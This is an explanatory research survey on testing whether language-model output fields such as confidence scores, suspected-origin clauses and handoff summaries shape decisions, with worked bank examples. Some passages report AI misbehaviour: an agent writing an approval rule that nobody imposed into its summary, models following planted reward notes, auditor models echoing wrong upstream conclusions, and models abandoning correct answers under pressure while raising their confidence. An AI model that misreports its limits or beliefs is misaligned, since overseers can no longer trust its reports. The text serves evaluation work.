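A shift of 2 points could still matter to a system that routes cases by token probability. If the cut-off were 0.60, the base model's average probability under the short prompt would be just below it when the prompt asks for a confidence and just above it when the prompt does not. Adding a stated confidence field could therefore change which cases go to a person, even if nothing reads the field.

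### How removal tests go wrong

When an experiment removes several fields at once, it is hard to tell which removal caused a change in the results. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, studied a pipeline in which one model drafts an answer, a grader criticizes it, and another model judges whether the criticism is right. The experiment deleted four fields from the grader's feedback at once: the error's category, its subtype, its risk level, and a statement that it truly was an error. Accuracy improved significantly in 4 of 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort, by between 4 and 12 points.

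Ekekezie considers two explanations. Labels such as "hallucinations" may have distracted the judging model from the argument, or the flat statement that the error was real may have made it defer too much. Less deference should have raised accuracy when the grader was wrong and lowered it when the grader was right. Accuracy mostly rose in the hardest cases where the grader was right, which favors the first explanation, but Ekekezie says that confirming this would require removing the fields one at a time.

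Removing fields one at a time can also hide their effect when one field makes up for the loss of another. Chatterjee tested two parts of the crossword solver that each accept answers the other has missed. On 1,204 clues, the solver lost 5 answers with one part switched off, 4 with the other off, and 99 with both off. Output fields might overlap in the same way. If the bank's model mentions missing payslips in both its explanation and its limitations, deleting either field leaves that information in the other. To detect this, the bank needs four versions of the output: one with both fields, one with neither, and one with each field alone.

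Formatting errors can also look like bad decisions. When Chatterjee removed three fields that classify the clue, Claude's score fell by 4.75 points (p = 0.015). The score fell because Claude had made 30 small formatting errors, such as an extra comma, and the software discarded those answers. When Chatterjee applied a parser that tolerated such errors to every version, the loss became a gain of 0.65 points, well within noise. Software that enforces the schema token by token would prevent most of these errors. Without it, a tester should count unreadable records separately from changed decisions.

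A shorter record also takes less time to write, which matters under a time limit. Cutting the full crossword prompt down to ask only for an answer and a confidence score reduced Gemini's average record from 194 tokens to 34 and its timeouts from 25.1% to 15.3%. Gemini then answered more clues, but the share it got right fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Chatterjee suggests that having to write an explanation discourages guessing, since a model that can't explain an answer keeps searching until its time runs out. The overall score doesn't reflect this drop in accuracy because the extra answers make up for the extra mistakes.

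*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports a larger gain from a shorter record. Models correctly restored jumbled expressions on 43.5% of 200 inputs when they didn't also have to explain them, compared with an average of 21% under the standard prompt. The two figures come from different sets of inputs, so easier cases may explain some of the gap.

### What a null result means

If the results of a removal test fall within a strict equivalence margin, asking for the field didn't noticeably change the model's answers on those cases. This result applies only to the model and prompt tested. Gemini and Claude both reason at length before writing the record, and Chatterjee suspects they reach their answers during that reasoning. A model that writes the record without reasoning first could behave differently.

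Other fields could have different effects too. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) gave models a classification task whose category definitions appeared only in the schema. Adding a required field before the prediction substantially improved accuracy for every model that had room to improve.

Deleting the field removes only the report of the model's uncertainty, so a null result doesn't rule out that the uncertainty shaped the decision. The test also doesn't measure how the field affects later readers, such as the crossword solver, which rejects any answer from Claude with a confidence below 85. In the 43 days before the championship, 99.5% of Claude's answers with a reported confidence of at least 90 were right, compared with only 16 of the 38 below 80. Without the confidence field, Claude would probably have given nearly the same answers, but the solver would have had no score to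 use in rejecting the bad ones. Gemini's cut-off was 50, and its reported confidence never fell below 80 in that period, so that gate, like the insurer's, was never triggered.

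## Removing or changing a field that another model reads

A field can have no effect on the decision of the model that wrote it and still determine the next decision, as Claude's confidence score did in the crossword system. The solver in that system is ordinary code, so anyone can look up its cut-off. A second language model has no such cut-off, so the way to find out how it uses a field is to change or remove the field and see whether its decisions change.

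### Holding the record fixed

Suppose the hypothetical bank adds a reviewing model, which reads each application and its finished record and then upholds or overturns the decision. The first model wrote the limitations after "decline", so they couldn't have influenced that decision. But the reviewing model has the whole record in its prompt before it writes anything, so "No payslips on file" might lead it to overturn the refusal.

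To test whether the limitations affect the reviewing model, the bank should take records it has already saved, delete the limitations from a copy of each, and give the model both versions with the same application and instructions. The rest of the record stays identical word for word, so the comparison excludes any effect of asking the first model for the field. Deleting the field from the first model's schema would be a poor test, because the first model might then write a different explanation or even make a different decision. The reviewing model's output can still vary between runs on the same input, so it has to read the original version twice to measure that variation.

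There is some reason to expect a second model to rely on a short, tidy field. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model undecided between two options can write the same thing in a structured field as a model sure of one. The next model receives the decision without the doubt, and may trust it too much because it is properly formatted. When they also passed along a signal of the first model's uncertainty, every model they tested became less overconfident.

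### Deleting one clause from an auditor model's reports

In September 2026, researchers published a large experiment of this kind, set in a simulated supply chain. Six language-model agents each handled one step, saw only that step's material, and could raise an alarm in a written report. A report contained the agent's observations and could also contain a conclusion, worded "Suspected origin: step N". The researchers planted one defect at one of the first five steps, equally often at each, and paired every such episode with a matching one that had no defect. They ran one chain on GPT-4.1 Mini and another on Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate auditor model, Qwen3-30B, then read the reports and named the step where the fault began.

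In episodes where none of the GPT chain's agents had proposed the true step, the auditor model found it 4.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five steps. When the same model read the raw documents from those episodes instead of the reports, it found the step 60.3% of the time, so it was capable of the task. But reports and documents differ in many ways, so this comparison can't identify what caused the low score. The researchers therefore deleted the suspected-origin clause from the reports and changed nothing else.

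| Chain | Agents' suggestion | Episodes | Right with clause | Right without | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Wrong | 5,864 | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 (35.3 to 46.9) |
| GPT | Right | 3,988 | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 (−25.5 to −4.9) |
| Claude | Wrong | 2,407 | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 (22.6 to 30.6) |
| Claude | Right | 6,439 | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 (−12.6 to −5.6) |

With the clause, the auditor model mostly repeated the agents. On the GPT chain, when the agents were wrong, it named a step they had proposed in 94.4% of episodes with the clause and in 3.4% without it. When they were right, the figure fell only from 95.9% to 58.4%. So without the clause, the auditor model worked from the observations rather than avoiding the agents' suggestions, and it often reached the agents' conclusion when that conclusion was true.

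The researchers checked whether accuracy had risen because the auditor model abstained on hard cases, but its abstention rate had fallen from 34.8% to 26.2%. They had also run the two conditions two days apart, so a change at the provider might have caused the results. When they shuffled both conditions into a single run, the gains were 41.3 and 29.0 points and the losses 15.7 and 9.2, nearly the same as before.

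A third concern was that the agents' free text might contain the answer anyway. This hardly mattered on the GPT chain, where the reports named the true step or the company responsible for it in only 4 of the 5,864 relevant episodes. On the Claude chain they did so in 31.5% of episodes, and excluding those reduced the gain from 26.7 points to 20.1. Where the Claude agents were right, the same exclusion increased the loss caused by deletion from 9.0 points to 25.2, though the remaining episodes are a selected minority. Overlap between fields had hidden part of the loss, as in other removal tests.

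GPT-4.1 Mini identified step 1 as the source of the fault in 95% of episodes with a missing document, but this tendency probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Deleting the clause produced a larger gain when documents were inconsistent with each other (47.3 points) than when one was missing (39.5 points). The gain was under 10 points for faults at the first two steps and 72.7 points for faults at the fifth.

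The researchers planned a placebo check but never collected the data for it, so we don't know what effect deleting some other clause would have had. Shortening the reports seems unlikely to explain the result, though, because it would have to raise accuracy when the agents were wrong and lower it when they were right.

### How far the result extends

With a second inexpensive auditor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gains were 38.3 and 25.9 points. The researchers then tried two stronger auditor models, and also built a second setting in which six vendors handle successive steps of delivering a piece of software. These are the results where the agents' suggestion was wrong:

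| Replication | Chain | Episodes | Right with clause | Right without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT | 199 | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude | 200 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT | 200 | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude | 200 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software delivery | GPT | 514 | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software delivery | Claude | 113 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

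The harm appeared every time, and no interval included zero. Using a more capable auditor model didn't reliably make the checking more independent. On the GPT chain, for example, GPT-5 recovered less after the deletion than the much cheaper Qwen3-30B had.

Deleting a correct suggestion hurt performance far less consistently. With the stronger auditor models, performance fell by 30.0 and 17.5 points on the GPT chain but only 4.5 and 1.5 points on the Claude chain, and chance could explain the last two drops. In the software setting, performance did not detectably fall on either chain. The reports there contained enough evidence to locate most faults without a suggestion, so a correct one added little.

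The auditor model also relayed false alarms. With a neutral prompt that allowed it to report no defect, it named no one in the 7,996 clean episodes where no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT chain's clean episodes and 62.6% of the Claude chain's.

The experiment's main hypothesis, which the researchers publicly registered before collecting data, was that agents told they shared responsibility would raise fewer alarms, and that the effect would grow with the length of the chain. The data didn't support it. The estimates were +1.1 points for the GPT chain and −1.3 for the Claude chain, and both intervals include zero. The deletion test, by contrast, was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. They did fix the protocols for the stronger auditor models and the software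 setting before collecting those data, but they don't call either replication confirmatory. The exploratory label matters less than it usually would because the effects are so large and the test was repeated so many times. The bigger limitation is that both settings are synthetic.

### Working out the net effect

Whether deletion helps overall depends on how often the agents are wrong. The researchers give a formula:

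net effect = P(wrong) × gain when wrong + P(right) × loss when right

The loss enters as a negative number. In the table of main results, the GPT chain's agents were wrong in 5,864 of 9,852 episodes, or 59.5%, and the Claude chain's in 2,407 of 8,846, or 27.2%. This gives:

GPT chain: 0.595 × 41.2 + 0.405 × (−14.7) ≈ +18.6 points

Claude chain: 0.272 × 26.7 + 0.728 × (−9.0) ≈ +0.7 points

The researchers report a much smaller overall change for the GPT chain, from 26.0% to 35.5%, or 9.5 points. Without the clause, the auditor model was right 45.2% of the time in one group and 55.7% in the other, so its accuracy over both groups together has to lie between those figures. The reported 35.5% is below both, so it must include other episodes with a defect, on which the auditor model did worse.

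The extra episodes may well be those in which no agent noticed the defect, since they contain no suggestion to classify as right or wrong and no clause to delete. If they made up just under half of the total and the auditor model got 21% of them right, about the rate expected from guessing, the overall figures would be 26.0% and 35.5%. This is only a reconstruction, and it fits the Claude chain less well. The reported figures there, 63.2% and 63.5%, are slightly above the 61.0% and 61.8% for the two groups combined, so the auditor model can't have been guessing on the extra episodes.

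The 18.6 points therefore apply to episodes in which the agents named a suspect, and the 9.5 points to a wider set of defective episodes. The first figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to show an auditor model the clause when there is one, and the second for estimating how many more faults the whole process would trace.

Setting the net effect to zero gives the error rate at which deletion starts to pay:

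break-even P(wrong) = loss / (gain + loss), with both taken as positive numbers

For the GPT chain this is 14.7 / 55.9, or 26%, and for the Claude chain 9.0 / 35.7, or 25%. The Claude chain's agents were wrong 27% of the time, almost exactly at the break-even point, which explains why deleting the clause did so little for that chain overall even though it changed the verdict in many episodes. A company can estimate its own agents' error rate from past cases with known answers. The gain and the loss have to come from its own auditor model as well, because both varied so much between models and settings. (The researchers don't recommend hiding the clause by default.)

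### A chain in which the reason mattered more

A short conclusion field doesn't dominate in every system. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had three models in sequence judge whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. Each model returned a stance, a confidence and a reason. The first model also read ten social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. The later models had the same official evidence, but in the relevant runs they didn't see the comments.

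The stance ran from −1 to +1. When the later models received the full message, they ended up, on average, 0.097 further towards recall than they did from the evidence alone. The shift was 0.067 when they received only the reason and 0.021 when they received only the stance and confidence. A written reason can reveal the stance, so these results don't show that the argument persuaded the later models. They do show that if a tester deleted the stance and confidence fields and most of the influence remained, it would be a mistake to conclude that the first model had little influence on the others.

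In the supply chain, the auditor model had only the agents' reports, while these later models had all the official evidence. But access to evidence may not be enough to protect a reader. In the software setting, the reports usually contained enough to find the fault, but the auditor model still followed the wrong suggestion.

### Changing the value instead of deleting it

Deleting a field can fail to reveal its influence, because the model reading it may rely on other information instead. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how much deletion can miss in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They trained pairs of models in which the first passes the second an answer, its evidence, and a probability that the answer is right. After training, they replaced that probability with either a marker meaning "unavailable" or a random number, and kept everything else the same.

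| Task | Accuracy with original confidence | Hidden | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, one earlier report | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Web search, two earlier reports | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Reviewing a logic answer | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Reviewing a maths answer | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

In the search tasks, either test would have revealed that the second model uses the confidence. In the review tasks, hiding the confidence lowered performance by only 0.3 and 1.3 points, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise, while replacing it with random values lowered performance by 2.7 and 5.6 points. The second model can judge a maths solution by reading it, so it manages without the confidence, but it uses any value it is given, even a worthless one.

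Random values also made the second model's own confidence scores less accurate. Fan and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. In maths review, the score rose from 0.08 with the original confidence value to 0.16 with no confidence value and 0.26 with random values.

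Fan and colleagues trained the second model to use the confidence field, giving extra weight during training to the words whose probabilities changed most when they hid it. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use the field, but a model without such training might ignore it. Their random values were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some may have been values that the first model seldom produces. Shuffling the real scores between records would break the link between each score and its case while keeping the mix of values realistic.

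### Four changes to the same field

A random value is one of several informative changes. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, propose a fuller procedure, which they call a counterfactual metadata audit. "Metadata" here means any annotation that a model can see but that isn't part of the task, such as a quality label or a score. The tester keeps the question, the options and the correct answer fixed, and then changes the annotation in four ways:

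1. Remove it.
2. Make it agree with the truth, by putting it on the correct option.
3. Move it to a wrong option.
4. Put it on every option.

Jia and Wu tried this on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they had trained on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In training, the correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". Every training answer was correct, so a model could learn to answer the questions, follow the note, or both.

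| Change to the note | What the figures measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Right answers | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| Moved to a wrong option | Choices of that wrong option | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| On every option | Right answers | 80% | 37% | 74% |

The first row averages over models trained with four different wordings of the note, and the last comes from earlier versions of the models. These models seem to work properly when the note is removed, since they still answer most questions correctly, but moving the note to a wrong option reduces their accuracy almost to zero. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose the marked wrong option only 12% to 16% of the time in the main comparison, and up to 32% in other runs.

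Putting the note on the correct option is the least revealing change for a model that already knows the answer, because the model makes the same choice whether it follows the note or solves the problem. The note can still change how the model scores the options. In a separate test on Qwen3 and Gemma, Jia and Wu compared the models' scores for the correct option and one wrong option. Putting the note on the correct option increased that option's lead from 13.4 to 23.7 for Qwen3 and from 11.6 to 20.2 for Gemma.

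When every option carries the note, its position no longer singles one out, so this version separates reliance on the note's position from disruption caused by the notes themselves. Qwen3 and Llama went back to answering the questions, scoring 5 to 11 points below comparable models trained without notes. Gemma's accuracy fell to 37%, although it had answered well without notes. A tester who only removed the note would have missed this difference between the models.

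The note's wording made little difference in training. A nonsense label, "(Florp: 5)", produced the same dependence, so the models had learned the note's correlation with the answer, which didn't require interpreting it as praise. They depended more on the note the more reliably it predicted the answer. On a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced note 5.3% of the time if the note had been right in half of the training examples, and 94.6% if it had always been right. Telling the models to ignore the note had almost no effect. Qwen3 still chose the marked wrong option on 97% of questions, and Gemma did so on all of them.

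The dependence also carried over to annotations that the models had never seen in training. Jia and Wu tested Gemma with eight formats, and in seven of them, including a confidence label, it answered at most 11% of questions correctly when the annotation favored a wrong option. A model trained on old records that contain confidence scores may learn to follow the score if high scores reliably accompanied the right decision in those records.

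These results all come from experiments with small models, invented annotations and multiple-choice questions. Jia and Wu also found that a version of Qwen3 trained only on general instructions, with no notes, followed the misplaced note 59.7% of the time. Part of the tendency may therefore exist before any training on notes, so ordinary models that read these fields could have it too.

### When the truth works and deletion doesn't

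Changing a field to match the truth is more informative when the original is false. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied agents on long tasks that write themselves a summary when they run out of room for their history. The instance that takes over continues from the earlier instance's summary alone. Some summaries contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, such as a claim that publishing a document required approval.

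Chu got mixed results from removing false restrictions from handoff summaries. Chu took 37 summaries that each contained one, restored the simulated workplace to the moment of the handoff, and ran the next instance four times on each version of the summary. The instance asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries, 119 when neutral filler of similar length replaced the restriction, and 114 when the restriction was deleted. Neither decrease was significant. Deleting a different sentence, as a control, left the count at 126. On the tasks used to develop the experiment, the filler had cut requests from 98% of runs to 59%, and a follow-up on new cases found an effect that Chu calls fragile (p = 0.027).

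Replacing the false restriction with the true permission stopped most of the requests. In one case, the permissions ledger allowed the agent to publish to the page "release-notes", but the agent asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2" and was rejected. It then wrongly reported in its summary that publishing needed approval. The next instance asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original summary, in all four with the filler, and in none when the summary stated the true permission.

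The corrected sentence also gave the next instance the name of the page, which it would otherwise have lacked. The correction therefore shows that the next instance acts on sentences of this kind, but it isn't enough to conclude that the false sentence caused the requests and that deletion failed to reveal this. The removal test is better evidence of how much the false sentence contributed.

### Applying the four changes to a confidence score

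A bank's record has one decision and one score, so the four changes must be adapted to fit it. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 past records for which it knows the right decision, and the first model got 800 of them right. The bank gives the reviewing model several versions of each record, using only scores that the first model often writes, and counts how many decisions are right after review. All the figures are invented.

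| Confidence in the record | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 830 |
| Original scores, run again | 828 |
| Removed | 824 |
| 90 on right decisions, 50 on wrong ones | 905 |
| 50 on right decisions, 90 on wrong ones | 690 |
| 80 on every record | 826 |

The fourth and fifth rows show that the reviewing model follows the score closely. Removing the field lowers the number of right decisions by only six, hardly more than the variation between repeat runs, so that test alone could wrongly suggest that the field has no effect. Removal changes so little because the original scores contain little information about which decisions are wrong. The bank could therefore gain up to 75 right decisions by giving the same model better scores. If all six rows had come out near 828, the reviewing model would probably be ignoring the score, and better scores would gain the bank nothing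 until it changed the model.

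## Checking whether choices follow the stated confidence

A tester who can't remove or overwrite a field can still check whether the decisions fit the confidence scores that come with them. The bank might be in this position if it buys its decisions from a vendor that won't change the schema. If a model uses its stated confidence to decide, its decisions should change when the confidence changes. They should also change with the stakes, because an 80% chance of being right may be good enough for a small loan and not for a large one.

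A good fit between stated confidence and decisions is evidence that the two are consistent, but it doesn't show that the confidence influenced the decisions, since a number written after a decision can agree with it in every record without having affected it. A bad fit is more informative because it rules out the simple account in which the model bases its decisions on its stated confidence. Even then, the decisions may still depend on an uncertainty inside the model that the stated number doesn't accurately reflect.

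### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RiskEval, a test in which a model can answer a question or abstain. A right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ (lambda) is a penalty stated in the prompt. The model also reports its confidence, c, that the answer is right.

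If c is the real chance of being right, the average score from answering is:

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if c(1 + λ) is at least λ. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives the lowest confidence at which the model should answer:

threshold = λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.909 when λ is 10, and 0.990 when λ is 100. If a model states a confidence of 0.70 and λ is 10, its expected score from answering is 0.70 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.3, so it should abstain. If it answers anyway, it loses an expected 2.3 points, which decision theorists call regret. Regret grows with the penalty, so Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. The normalized regret in this example is 2.3 / 11 = 0.209, which is also the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold (0.909 − 0.700).

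They tested ten models, all released in 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the abstention rate hardly changed either. The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where only near-certainty would justify answering. On HLE, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 at penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold for answering is at least 0.909. Its choices agreed with the threshold only 26% of the time.

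At low penalties, the models scored well on this kind of agreement only because answering everything is the right policy when the threshold is low. An overconfident model can also look consistent, however often it is wrong, if it always answers and nearly always states high confidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking, for example, agreed with the threshold 49% of the time on HLE at high penalties, nearly twice as often as GPT-5-mini, but its average stated confidence was 0.94.

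Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use the confidence when deciding and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention, regret and agreement with the threshold stayed about the same.

This is strong evidence that these models didn't apply the rule implied by their own stated confidence, but weaker evidence about why. The prompt never stated the threshold, so a model had to work it out from λ, and a model that skipped the arithmetic would behave the same as one that ignored its confidence. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal probability, and that its choices might fit the internal probability better. Experiments that alter confidence inside a model do find an effect on abstention.

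### Letting code apply the threshold

Ordinary code can make the choice instead, since it has both the stated confidence and the penalty. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if code had abstained for it whenever its confidence fell below the threshold. These are results for HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with every score divided by 1 + λ:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
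|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The gains are large, and all ten models improved. But a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than every figure in the table, so much of the gain comes from answering less often rather than from choosing the right questions to answer. GPT-5-nano is the clearest case. It seldom stated a confidence high enough to pass, so the code abstained almost every time and the score was close to zero.

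The threshold has to score above 0 to show that the confidence scores are useful. On GPQA Diamond it narrowly did so for three of the ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.181 to +0.007. Even a perfect record would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100, so any positive score would be small. For the bank, the equivalent comparison is with sending every case to a loan officer. A confidence threshold that does no better than that adds nothing, even if it does much better than letting the model decide alone.

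The threshold can also lower the score when a model is underconfident. On GSM8K, it reduced GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. The model's stated confidence averaged only 0.81 on these easy problems, but it got far more than 81% of them right, so the code discarded correct answers.

Overconfidence is the more common problem. All the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* overestimated their chances of succeeding at tasks, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. With such a model, a threshold of 0.909 lets through answers that have much less than a 90.9% chance of being right. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated or someone first corrects them using past cases.

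### When the model's goals are unknown

RiskEval assumes that the model is trying to maximize the score in the prompt, which may not be true. Training might have left the model with a strong preference for giving an answer rather than none. Its choices could then follow its confidence closely and still look irrational under the prompt's scoring rules.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing what the model is trying to achieve. In both, the tester makes two separate requests for each case in a set, one asking the model for the probability of an outcome and the other asking it to make a choice.

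The sufficiency test asks whether the choice contains information about the truth that the stated probability leaves out, so it needs cases with known outcomes. Suppose the bank uses past loans that it knows were repaid or not, and finds 200 for which the model stated a 70% chance of repayment. In separate requests, the model approved half of these applicants and declined the other half:

| Model's choice | Loans | Repaid |
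|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 82 |
| Decline | 100 | 58 |

Overall, 140 of the 200 applicants repaid, so the stated 70% is calibrated for the group as a whole. But the applicants the model approved repaid much more often than those it declined. If the stated probability had reflected all the information the model used to choose, both groups would have repaid at about the same rate. The model must therefore have used information about the applicants that the stated probability did not reflect.

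A model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass the sufficiency test, because its choices would contain no information. It would fail the monotonicity test, which checks whether choices shift in order as the stated probability rises. If the only options are "approve" and "decline", approvals should become more common. The expected pattern is less simple with a third option, such as referring the case to a person, because a sensible model might refer few hopeless cases, many middling ones, and few excellent ones.

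Yamin and colleagues handle this by giving each option a value between 0 and 1, which represents how much better that option becomes when the outcome is good. They then check whether any set of values makes the average rise steadily. In this invented example, "decline" has a value of 0, "refer" 0.5 and "approve" 1:

| Stated chance of repayment | Decline | Refer | Approve | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
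| Lowest fifth | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Second fifth | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.300 |
| Middle fifth | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.450 |
| Fourth fifth | 15% | 35% | 50% | 0.675 |
| Highest fifth | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.900 |

Referrals rise and then fall, but the average value increases at every step, so the model passes. The test's result is the smallest step, 0.150 here. A positive result is a strict pass. Zero is a weak pass: the choices never move the wrong way but fail to respond at one or more steps. A negative result is a violation, because no set of values can make the choices fit the order of the stated probabilities.

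The experiment covered four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Each combination of model and task used 200 cases, repeated five times.

| Model | Sufficiency | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the choice | Monotonicity: strict | Weak | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
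| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Failed 4 of 4 | 6.2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Failed 4 of 4 | 4.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Failed 4 of 4 | 5.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Failed 4 of 4 | 15.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. Nine satisfied monotonicity strictly, six satisfied it weakly, and one, Llama on fever, violated it by a small margin (−0.011). Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix the sufficiency failures. This makes sense because recalibration can't add information that the probabilities didn't already contain.

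The third column measures how serious the failures are. Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability together with the model's choice. They conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, and the averages support this. In half of the 16 combinations, adding the choice didn't reliably improve the prediction. But the results vary a lot between tasks. On heart disease, adding the choice cut the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model, and DeepSeek R1, which did well on other tasks, did worst. So a bank, for example, couldn't assume that a good result on one kind of loan would carry over to another.

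Random variation could also explain some failures of the sufficiency test. If a model's stated probability varies between requests, a separate choice provides a second noisy measure of the same underlying belief, and two such measures predict better than one. The model could then fail the test even if its stated probabilities omit nothing on average.

Yamin and colleagues show that a model passes both tests exactly when its behavior is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision maker who really holds the stated beliefs. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove that the model holds those beliefs than to confirming that it does. A sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

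### Following the confidence but ignoring the stakes

RiskEval found choices that barely responded to anything, and the monotonicity test found choices that mostly moved in the right order. Both results can be true of the same model, because the monotonicity test never varies the stakes. Here is an invented model that would pass one test and fail the other. The bank tells it how much a default costs compared with the profit on a repaid loan:

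| Stated chance of repayment | Approved if a default costs 4 times the profit (threshold 0.80) | Approved if a default costs 19 times the profit (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 92% | 91% |
| 0.95 and above | 99% | 99% |

Approvals rise with the stated probability in both columns. But the model uses a cut-off of about 0.80 whatever a default costs, so at the higher cost it approves a group of applicants it should decline. The bank has to vary the cost in the prompt and sort the results by stated probability to detect this.

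Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a very similar test with newer models. The three tasks were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each of 500 cases per task. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

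Twelve of those decisions covered four levels of stakes, each worded in three ways. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, told that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won four points or lost one. All three wordings imply a 20% cut-off, so a model that acts on its beliefs should make the same choice in each.

In the weaker models, the probability cut-off for acting shifted with the wording and was often higher when the decision was presented as a bet. These differences mostly disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose cut-offs were close to the ones the prompts implied.

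Smolin and Wilder also tested how well a single number could summarize a model's behavior in each case. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One stated probability did nearly as well. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that the researchers got from using all the other answers together.

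These results are much better than RiskEval's, probably in part because the models are newer, but the tasks also differed. The cut-offs in Smolin and Wilder's prompts ranged from 5% to 33%, whereas the models in RiskEval failed when the threshold rose above 90%. RiskEval's models also had to decide whether to withhold their own answers, which training may have discouraged, rather than whether to screen a patient. GPT-5.6 Terra might still answer too often on RiskEval's task at a penalty of 10.

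Each answer came from a separate prompt, so the stated probability wasn't in front of the model when it made its decisions and can't have caused any of them. The close fit has to come from a common cause, such as a shared assessment of the case. The bank could use a stated probability like this to predict what its model will do, but it can't tell from these results whether deleting the field would change any decisions.

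### Answers that change while the confidence stays put

RiskEval changed the stakes and found that the choices stayed the same. The opposite failure occurs when the choice changes but the stated confidence doesn't reflect the change.

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, showed ten models computer-generated scenes, such as stacks of blocks and gear trains, and asked one open-ended question about each. The right answers were known exactly because a program had generated the scenes. Each model gave an answer, a justification and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then saw three replies supposedly from other models, all making the same claim in the same words, and gave a final answer with a new confidence. The three replies always contradicted the model's first answer, so they were wrong whenever the model had been right.

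Some models abandon correct answers when simply asked for a final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 12.8% of the time. Jawaid and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's rate in a control condition with no replies, much as researchers subtract the variation between repeated runs in a removal test.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, above the control rate | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
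|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3 points | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52.3 points | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.8 points | 0.677 | 0.671 |
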